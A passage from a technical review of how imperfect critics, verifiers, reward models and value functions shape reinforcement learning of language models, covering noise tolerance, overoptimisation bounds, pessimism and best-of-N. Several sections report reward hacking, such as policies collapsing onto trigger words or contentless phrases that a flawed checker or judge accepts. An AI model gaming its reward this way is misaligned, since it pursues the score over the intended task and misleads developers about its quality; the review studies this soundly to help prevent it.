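- If J is below zero, bad outputs become more common and the policy unlearns what it knew.

A larger positive J makes learning faster. The formula predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same result as a perfect critic, which is why Rad and colleagues say that noise affects the speed of learning but not its outcome. If training includes a KL penalty, the prediction is instead that the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. It ends up better than the reference policy but not perfect if J is positive, and worse than the reference policy but not completely collapsed if J is negative.

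J has a close connection to the tests described earlier. Balanced accuracy is the critic's accuracy on an equal mix of good and bad outputs:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR))/2 = 1/2 + J/2

Testing whether J is above zero is therefore a classifier two-sample test, with the critic as the classifier and the good and bad outputs as the two samples. A critic with J = 0.1 has a balanced accuracy of 55%, which takes about 620 labelled outputs to distinguish from chance. Ordinary accuracy can be high even when J is zero. If 90% of outputs are bad, for example, a critic that rejects everything is right 90% of the time.

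### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random to produce a chosen J. They trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, ran each setting five times and measured how many of 594 held-out problems the policy solved on its first attempt. The base policy solved about 12.8%.

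| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matched the theory in every row. The critic in the last row had a balanced accuracy of 45%, only slightly worse than a coin flip, yet training against it destroyed almost all of the policy's ability. A developer who checked this critic on 50 good and 50 bad outputs would measure an accuracy of 50% or better nearly one time in five. Rad and colleagues suggest that a length limit may also have sped up the collapse. As the policy got worse, it may have written more programs that ran past the limit, and the researchers' software gave those a reward of zero even if they would have been correct.

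The experiment doesn't show whether noise changes only the rate, because the runs with a J of 0.3 or 0.7 were still behind the perfect critic when training ended and might have caught up with longer training.

In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives in this experiment. The formula may explain why. It gives the gap between good and bad outputs as J/σ, and σ is small for a critic that rejects all bad programs and most good ones, because that critic rarely gives any reward. At the base policy's average accuracy, its gap is more than twice as large as that of the critic that accepts 70% of bad programs. Late in training, the critic that accepts 70% of bad programs should do better, because the theory also predicts that the share of bad outputs shrinks more slowly when a critic rejects some good ones.

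### Random errors in other experiments

The theory assumes that the critic treats all bad outputs alike. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that check answers during training, to see how well this assumption holds. Many verifiers are unit tests or answer-matching rules rather than learned critics, but the optimiser responds to a wrong reward the same way whichever kind gave it.

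In the survey's terms, an error is random if it depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on another property of the output, such as its format. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate, and that random errors mostly just slow learning.

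The best-known evidence that training can tolerate wrong rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of them. With correct rewards, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With 40% of questions reversed, it still reached 72.0%. Training on the reversed questions pushed the policy toward wrong answers, so what it learned from the other 60% must have more than made up for this. With half the questions reversed, J is zero and training failed.

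The tolerance depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its accuracy fell to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of questions. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning and not collapse. They put the difference down to Llama's weaker reasoning ability. (They used PPO instead of GRPO, so the formula is only a guide to their results.)

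Other studies in the survey found larger losses. When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random, performance fell by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. They trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty, and the theory predicts a worse final result with that penalty. They also left out a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about six points in a short test.

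*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the claim that training tolerates very noisy labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of one set of supposedly wrong labels were right, which could make training on wrong labels look safer than it is. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two findings by pointing out that a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it is most likely to give again, rather than random noise.

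Even random rewards have produced large gains. The survey describes work by Shao and colleagues in which they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may have amplified a useful habit the model already had, the model may have memorised benchmark questions, or strong models may gain from random rewards for some other reason. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that J was above zero, particularly if the model may already have been trained on the benchmark.

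### What exploitable errors do

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and exploitable errors directly. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task in which a program can always find the right answer. They then added one chosen error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters:

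| Error added to the checker | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing a word that tends to accompany good work | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing a word that tends to accompany bad work | 0.6% |

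The base policy solved 20.6% under the sampling settings used in training, and 53.3% when sampling favoured its more likely outputs. Most of these flawed checkers were therefore still better than none, and only the last made the policy worse than it was before training.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Systematic false positives gave the policy no incentive to change. When the checker accepted nearly right answers, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50, so the reward no longer distinguished right answers from near misses.

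In the collapse, the policy adopted the whole style of response in which the word usually appeared, not just the word itself. In that style, it tended to produce an arbitrary number instead of doing the arithmetic. The other word usually appeared at the start of careful solutions, so the policy could use it and still reason correctly.

Egashira and colleagues measured this association with what they call conditional advantage. They calculated the advantage each output would have had under a perfect checker, then averaged it over the outputs containing the trigger. A negative value means those outputs are worse than average. They ran 51 further experiments on OLMo3-7B, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

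| Share of initial outputs with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with bad outputs caused collapse. A rarer phrase with almost the same association gradually disappeared during training, while phrases associated with good outputs led to a plateau.

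Neither the error rate nor J would have predicted this. The checker in the first row rejected only wrong answers without the phrase, so its initial J was about 0.85. The same OLMo model reached 87.4% with a checker that accepted half of wrong answers at random, which gives a J of only 0.5. The first checker's initial J was correct, but its false positive rate rose as the policy produced the phrase more often.

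The error also has to be reliable for the policy to exploit it. When the word that had caused collapse earned a false reward only 80% of the time, the policies no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they stopped exploiting it. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word couldn't exploit the error either, and it trained almost as if the checker were perfect.

In the best-of-N example, an output type with a probability of only 0.1% did harm, whereas here a phrase in 5.9% of outputs did not. Part of the reason may be that these checkers accepted every right answer, so a correct solution earned as much as an exploit. A weak critic lacks this protection because it rejects some good outputs. At the earlier TPR of 70% and FPR of 50%, a good output has an average advantage of +0.32, but a bad output that the critic always accepts has an advantage of +0.92. Whenever the policy samples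 such an output, training reinforces it almost three times as strongly as a good one. Too little data therefore makes a critic more likely to have exploitable errors and also reduces the reward for the good outputs that compete with exploits.

### Learned judges and reward models

The errors in these controlled experiments were artificial, but learned critics have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which about 94% of a policy's outputs became the same contentless phrase because a language-model judge accepted it. In another ten runs, with a judge that only accepted or rejected answers, five collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. They also report a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But 81% accuracy would be high for a reward model on human preferences,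 so no single accuracy threshold separates helpful critics from harmful ones across tasks.

Lv and colleagues tested something closer to a reward model with too little data. They took reward models with accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85% from different points in one training run on human judgements of helpfulness, then trained Qwen-2.5-7B against each. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies. The 85% model's policy had a net lead of only 4 percentage points over the 75% model's, but 25 points over the 65% model's. They didn't compare the policies with the base policy, so the result shows that the weakest critic was much less useful than the other two, but not that it was worse than none. Its scores also varied less between outputs, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this lower variation from that of lower accuracy.

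Gupta and Joshi warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Nearly all the measured error rates also come from fixed sets of outputs, but during training a critic has to score whatever the policy has learned to produce.

### When a value function has too little data

A value function predicts the reward still to come, and a poor one harms training in a different way. *Le Critique* (2026) distinguishes between using these predictions as a baseline to subtract from the reward and using them in place of rewards the policy has not yet received (bootstrapping).

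A bad baseline makes training noisier without changing its average direction. Suppose a policy answers yes or no with equal probability, and yes earns 1 while no earns 0. For each sampled answer, the optimiser changes the logit for yes in proportion to (reward − baseline) times +0.5 if the answer was yes, or times −0.5 if it was no. With the correct baseline of 0.5, both answers give an update of +0.25. With a baseline of 10, yes gives −4.5 and no gives +5. The average is still +0.25, but it takes about 360 samples to bring the standard error of that average down to 0.25. The baseline cancels because it multiplies +0.5 and −0.5 equally often. More generally, the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer adds nothing to the average update.

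Noise can still ruin a training run. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For roughly the first 150 steps, the value function predicted rewards less accurately than a simple average, and the policy's success rate stayed low and unstable. In a second game, they added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained value function. Performance fell steadily as the noise increased and collapsed at a standard deviation of 10, about 20 times the size of a typical prediction.

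The early trouble came partly from a shortage of data. Training the value function for 200 steps before updating the policy made learning faster and more stable. Replacing the value function's predictions with the average reward for the first 25 or 50 steps did too.

Pan and colleagues locate the point at which a value function becomes worse than that average by calculating its explained variance:

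explained variance = 1 − Var(reward − prediction)/Var(reward)

Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant. It is negative if the value function's errors vary more than the true values do, in which case subtracting its predictions adds more noise than it removes. A developer who drops a bad value function can still use the average reward as a reasonable baseline, as GRPO does. A model trained by choosing between the two baselines according to the sign of explained variance solved 60% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 31% for PPO with its value function and 16% for GRPO.

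A value function can also be harmless but useless. *Hista and Numca* (2026) found that the values PPO learned for language models were nearly identical to the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt. These values showed how hard the prompt was, which GRPO can estimate without a value function, but not which steps in a response had helped.

Bootstrapping from a weak critic is more dangerous than using it as a baseline, because bootstrapping changes the average direction of the policy update. Suppose a policy can continue a proof in two ways. Approach A succeeds 50% of the time and approach B 30%, but the value function predicts 40% for A and 60% for B. Training on these predictions will favour B, however many samples it uses. If the policy is instead trained on whether each finished proof succeeds, the updates will favour A on average, even with the same predictions as a baseline.

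Most PPO implementations blend the two approaches with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains that a smaller λ relies more on predictions, which can reduce noise but biases the updates and makes them more sensitive to the value function's errors. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving only the final reward minus the baseline, and the bias disappears. In DeepSeek-R1's experiments, which *Hista and Numca* cites, PPO consistently did better with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.95.

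Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, studied the trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They measured how closely an update points in the direction that would truly increase the reward, using the cosine of the angle between the two. For a batch of B outputs, the average cosine is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures noise and c is the cosine that an unlimited batch would give. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν, but c is a ceiling, and bootstrapping from an imperfect value function lowers it. With invented values, a bootstrapped method might have c = 0.6 and ν = 100, and GRPO c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. At a batch size of 100, the bootstrapped method's updates point in a better direction (0.42 against 0.29). At 10,000 GRPO is far ahead (0.91 against 0.60).

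The experiments followed this pattern. PPO generally did better with small batches, so a biased value function can be better than none when outputs are scarce. On maths problems with a batch size of 1,024, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that bootstrapped most, but only matched the versions that bootstrapped less. However, Wei and colleagues gave their value functions considerable help. The ones for maths had been trained in advance and received the reference answer and a worked solution, which the policy never saw. A value function with little data and no such help would probably limit PPO's performance more, so GRPO would overtake it at a smaller batch size.

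## How much optimisation can a given amount of data support?

A developer with few comparisons would like a rule for converting the number of comparisons into a limit on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves don't provide one, because their coefficients varied irregularly with dataset size. Aouad and colleagues came closer in 2026 by deriving an upper bound on the gain in gold reward possible with M comparisons and K nats of KL divergence. This bound rises very slowly with M.

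The formula describes diminishing returns but not harm. Theories that include harm make assumptions about the critic's errors, and most of their guarantees require critics far more accurate than a small dataset is likely to produce.

### Two limits on the gain

The model replaces language with a long list of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. An annotator compares M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt that will come later. The base policy picks a relevant response without knowing any rewards, so it averages μ. An optimised policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Its gain over the base policy then satisfies

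gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof treats the two terms separately. For K, it uses a standard inequality from information theory: a policy K nats from the base policy can't raise the average of a quantity f above K plus the logarithm of the base policy's average of e^f. Let f be t times the reward's distance above μ, for any positive t. Because rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

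gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This limit applies even to a policy chosen with full knowledge of the gold rewards.

The second term comes from counting the responses in the data. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so every other response has an expected reward of μ. At best, the policy finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, or chooses a response with expected reward μ if they are all worse. The expected value of that maximum exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

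| Relevant comparisons (pM) | KL at which the two limits meet | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 nats | 2.47σ |
| 100 | 5.3 nats | 3.26σ |
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.90σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ |

Going from 100 relevant comparisons to 10,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. The ceiling is also loose when data is scarce. With ten relevant comparisons it is 2.47σ, but the best of 20 normal draws averages only 1.87σ, and ten comparisons can't reliably identify that best draw.

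### Ten times the data buys about 2.3 nats

Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow like log(pM). If K grows more slowly, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused, and if it grows faster, the extra optimisation can't raise the ceiling. With ten times as many comparisons, K can therefore increase by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. In best-of-N, an extra 2.3 nats corresponds to a tenfold increase in N, so N can grow in proportion to the dataset.

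This advice covers how to change K, but not which value to start with. That value depends on p, which represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and nobody can observe p directly.

The rate at which useful KL grows with data is also uncertain. A construction that nearly attains the ceiling takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair of them once. The best gain from that dataset is at least a constant times σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}. For large K and M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling, but the useful KL can differ by a factor of 2. With p = 1 and M = 10,000, the construction covers 141 responses and supports about 5 nats, whereas the upper bound allows 9.9. Ten times the data adds only 1.15 nats in the construction. A developer who found that 6 nats worked well with 20,000 comparisons might therefore try a limit between 3.7 and 4.8 nats with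 2,000 comparisons of the same kind.

### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues ran the experiment in which gold reward's peak rose with √log M for a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, and they also tested reward models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, enough for best-of-N to reach a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also tried exponential tilting, which weights each response by the exponential of a constant times its score. This approximates the policy that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach.

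The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward (R²) each growth law explained in four of the ten settings:

| Reward model and labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion, exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

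The data clearly favour slow growth over growth with √M. For the smallest model, they barely separate √log M from log M, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles as M rises from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and over that range √log M is almost linear in log M. Statistical tests did favour √log M for the two larger models with exact labels.

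The fits are better evidence for the slow growth than for the model's explanation of it. No response in the training data appeared in more than one pair. Because the model treats rewards as independent, such pairs would show only which of their two responses won. A winner averages 0.56σ above the mean, so under the model the gain could not exceed 0.56σ, however many pairs there were. The test prompts were also new, so none of their responses had been compared. The reward models must have relied on features that responses share, which the model represents only through p.

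The fits also concern the height of the peak. The advice about K concerns its location, for which the researchers fitted no law.

### Why this theory contains no harm

The ceiling stays flat once K passes log(1 + 2pM). The critic used in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. For any policy that relies on the same comparisons, the average score therefore equals the average gold reward, so optimising against this critic can't lower expected gold reward at any K. The warning that too large a K risks overoptimisation is based on experiments, not on the theorem.

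Optimising against a critic can do harm only if its scores are not expectations in this sense. A critic that scored by expectation would never have ranked the rare answers with invented sources above everything else, because its data would not justify that score. Ordinary training does not rule out such rankings, because it selects scores that make the observed labels likely, and many different scores for unfamiliar outputs may fit those labels equally well.

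### Maximum likelihood and pessimism

Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make the observed labels most likely. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) showed that a policy trained on such scores can fail no matter how many comparisons there are. They assume that gold reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy picks the highest-scoring output, with no KL limit.

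Their counterexample has four outputs. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second:

| Output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B, which differ only in feature 2. The other, between B and C, is the only evidence about feature 1. B is much worse than C, but under the Bradley–Terry model it still wins 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood gives feature 1 a positive weight, and the policy chooses A or B. More comparisons of A with B can't correct the mistake. Held-out comparisons collected in the same way would rarely reveal it either, since almost all of them would also be between A and B.

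With many comparisons, the policy chooses A about 27% of the time and D otherwise, for an average reward of −0.17. A base policy that always produced C would score 0, so using the critic would lower its average reward.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this failure with pessimism. They find all the weights reasonably consistent with the comparisons, then judge each policy by the lowest reward any of those weights would give it. The penalty for relying on a feature is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons that measured it. If 10,000 comparisons measured feature 2 and one measured feature 1, the penalty for relying on feature 1 is about 100 times as large. The pessimistic policy's loss relative to always choosing D shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

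Their general bound has a similar form. Leaving out a small regularisation term, with probability 1 − δ the pessimistic policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most

constant × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ) × coverage

where d is the number of features. Coverage, which is worse when larger, measures how much the comparison policy relies on features that the data rarely tested. The comparison policy can be the base policy. The method measures features from a reference point that the developer chooses, and placing this point at the base policy's average features makes the coverage term zero. It follows that, with probability 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy is at least as good as the base policy. With very little data, it may simply stay there.

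The bound's constants are too large to give a usable sample size. γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards widens. If rewards run from −5 to 5, γ is about 1/150, which multiplies the required number of comparisons by roughly 23,000.

A developer can calculate coverage if the reward model is a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, because the features are then the language model's activations. Most developers train the whole network instead, and Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable in that case. Their error bound for such nonlinear models also doesn't shrink to zero as data grows. They suggest the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near outputs that the data covers.

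### Best-of-N and squared error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the critic as given. They assume only that its mean squared error on the base policy's outputs, ε², is known to be small, and make no assumption about features. Gold rewards lie between 0 and R.

Selection methods are compared with a target policy that produces better outputs. The target's coverage, C, is its probability of producing an output divided by the base policy's, averaged over the target's outputs. If the target draws evenly from the best 1% of the base policy's outputs, C is 100. Every selection method falls short of such a target by at least ε√C/4 on some problem. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

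For best-of-N, once N is somewhat larger than C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √(Nε²)

The first part falls with N, because more draws make it more likely that one is as good as the target's. The second part rises, because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the critic's worst errors overrate those outputs, the mean squared error on the selected outputs can be N times as large. With ε = 0.05, the root-mean-square error √(Nε²) could then reach 1 at N = 400. Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which the loss grows this way, through errors on outputs that are rare under the base policy.

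Even the best choice of N can leave a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), which is larger than ε when the error is small. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01. But tuned best-of-N is close to optimal when the target makes no output much more likely than its average ratio suggests, as in the best-1% example and in tasks with only right and wrong answers.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each output the weight

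max( 0, (score − λ)/β )

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1. It then accepts or rejects outputs at random in proportion to their weights. Suppose four equally likely outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.1, the algorithm always returns the highest-scoring output. With β = 0.2, it returns that output 75% of the time and the second-highest 25%. With β = 0.5, the highest-scoring output's share falls to 47.5%, and any of the four can be returned.

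The algorithm can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of about R/β, however many samples it draws. With a well-chosen β, the loss is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee, and drawing more samples can't push performance below the guaranteed level. Choosing β this way requires knowing C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't.

The researchers tried both methods on elementary maths problems, using a small language model (Phi-3-Mini) and four reward models. These are the changes in accuracy relative to the base policy, with up to 8,192 samples:

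| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 went past the break-even point. Pessimism prevented that loss but offered no clear benefit with the two largest reward models. The comparison favours pessimism because it uses the best β for pessimism but a fixed N of 8,192 for best-of-N.

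### The dispute over best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N than the 2025 paper, which Block co-wrote. They argue that squared error is the wrong measure. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which output best-of-N selects. And when people only compare outputs, nobody observes a numerical gold reward to measure the error against.

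Win rate, the probability that an output beats a fresh draw from the base policy, can replace average reward. The critic's error, e, is then the probability that it ranks two base-policy outputs in the wrong order. Without ties, e is 1 minus pairwise accuracy, which a developer can estimate from held-out comparisons if the labels are correct.

By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues can do much worse, even with the best β.

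The two results are compatible because rare outputs with extreme rewards can greatly change the average reward but barely affect the win rate. A policy that gives a slightly better answer 99% of the time and a disastrous one the other 1% has a win rate of about 99%, yet its average reward may be terrible. The problems on which best-of-N is suboptimal for average reward depend on such rare outputs. A developer choosing between the two analyses has to decide how much worse a disastrous answer is than a merely inferior one.

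According to both papers, best-of-N can degrade when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top 1/c of outputs, where c limits the amount of optimisation. With c = 16 and 1,600 samples, the program returns a random one of the 100 highest-scoring outputs. Drawing more samples only makes the cutoff for the top sixteenth more precise, so the KL divergence stays near log 16, or 2.8 nats.

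One step in their proof shows how accurate a critic must be to guarantee no harm. Judged by the critic's own scores, best-of-N beats a fresh draw with probability N/(N + 1). The true win rate can be lower by at most N times e. For it to stay above 50% in the worst case, the critic needs the following accuracy:

| N | Win rate by the critic's scores | Pairwise accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 91.7% |
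| 4 | 80% | 92.5% |
| 16 | 94% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% |

Reward models trained on human preferences rarely come close to these accuracies. The bound allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors, so a critic that does not meet it may still be useful, like the one in the earlier example, which had 60% accuracy and purely independent noise.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when true reward falls below the base policy's. They also require the critic to have a positive correlation, r, with true reward over the base policy's outputs. Without this condition, a critic that rewarded bad outputs would count as hacked, even though it was never a reasonable proxy.

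They proved a lower bound on the true gain that requires no particular distribution of rewards. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, which equals C − 1 in the notation used for best-of-N. Take the critic's standardised score and subtract r times the standardised true reward. Over the base policy's outputs, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Moving to a new policy can raise that mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and any further rise in the score must come from true reward. The only other condition is that the new policy never produces an output that was impossible under the base policy.

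If scores are normally distributed, the bound gives these guaranteed gains for a critic with 60% pairwise accuracy (r = 0.31) and one with 86% (r = 0.9). The conversion from correlation to accuracy assumes that true rewards are normal too:

| How the policy selects outputs | KL (nats) | Guarantee, 60% accuracy | Guarantee, 86% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights each by 1 + 0.3 × its standardised score | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.19 |
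| Top half | 0.7 | −0.49 | +0.40 |
| Top sixteenth | 2.8 | −5.5 | +0.31 |
| Top hundredth | 4.6 | −21.9 | −1.9 |

A negative number means only that the theorem can't rule out a loss of that size. The theorem guarantees a small gain for the weaker critic, but only with very gentle reweighting. For the better critic, the guarantee ends between 2.8 and 4.6 nats, well within the range that best-of-N experiments cover.

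To estimate r, a developer needs true rewards for a sample of the base policy's outputs. The other terms in the bound depend only on the critic's scores and the two policies' probabilities, so the check requires no human judgements of the optimised policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has risen. However, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive, so failing the check doesn't prove that the critic is useless.

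The divergence has to account for the states that the policy's actions lead to. Comparing the probabilities of responses is enough for a single response to a prompt, but in a task with many steps, small changes at each step can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a simulation of insulin treatment where the proxy reward favoured lower costs over patient health. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. A chi-squared penalty on the probabilities of individual actions gave −74.8 at its best setting, slightly below the base policy. Applying the penalty to the combinations of patient states and actions that the policy reached gave −47.6.

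## Does held-out accuracy show that a critic is good enough?

Held-out accuracy measures how often a critic agrees with the labels on a fixed set of pairs collected before optimisation began. But optimisation needs the critic to correctly rank the outputs that the policy produces as it changes. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores of those outputs to differ enough for the policy to learn.

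High accuracy on a fixed set of held-out pairs does not guarantee that a critic is good enough. It predicts best-of-N results fairly well, but in several experiments, reinforcement learning against a more accurate critic produced a worse policy.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied Qwen3 language models as judges of creative writing. Each judge read two stories written for the same prompt and named the better one. "Answer-only" judges gave a verdict immediately, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first.

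The researchers took pairs of stories from Reddit and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold evaluator, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels for about 21,800 story pairs to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On held-out pairs, the thinking judges were more accurate at every size. The 4-billion-parameter thinking judge reached 83.2%, up from 60.0% before training.

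Next, Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better story in each pair. The gold evaluator compared the policies' stories every 10 steps, for about 460 steps. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

The table shows how far the best policy trained with an answer-only judge was ahead of the best one trained with a thinking judge of the same size:

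| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
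| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate kind of judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for the difference excludes zero. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 67%.

Policies trained with thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The size of the fall is uncertain because ratings in these runs could change by more than 100 points in ten steps. But an accuracy of about 83% on fixed pairs did not prevent overoptimisation within a few hundred steps.

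Training the judge longer didn't always help either. Raychev and colleagues saved a thinking judge at seven points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version.

One possible explanation is that accuracy counts mistakes but doesn't measure their effect on the policy. For a given pair, let Δ measure how much more strongly the policy favours the truly better story than the reference policy does. If the judge picks the wrong story, the gradient of the DPO loss changes by

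β∇Δ

where β is the strength of DPO's regularisation and ∇Δ is the direction in which the policy's weights would have to move to increase Δ fastest. This direction differs from pair to pair. Mistakes on unrelated pairs may partly cancel out, but mistakes that all favour the same habit, such as a stock opening line, add up. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore push a policy in different directions. Raychev and colleagues did not measure whether this happened in their runs.

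### How far to trust the reversal

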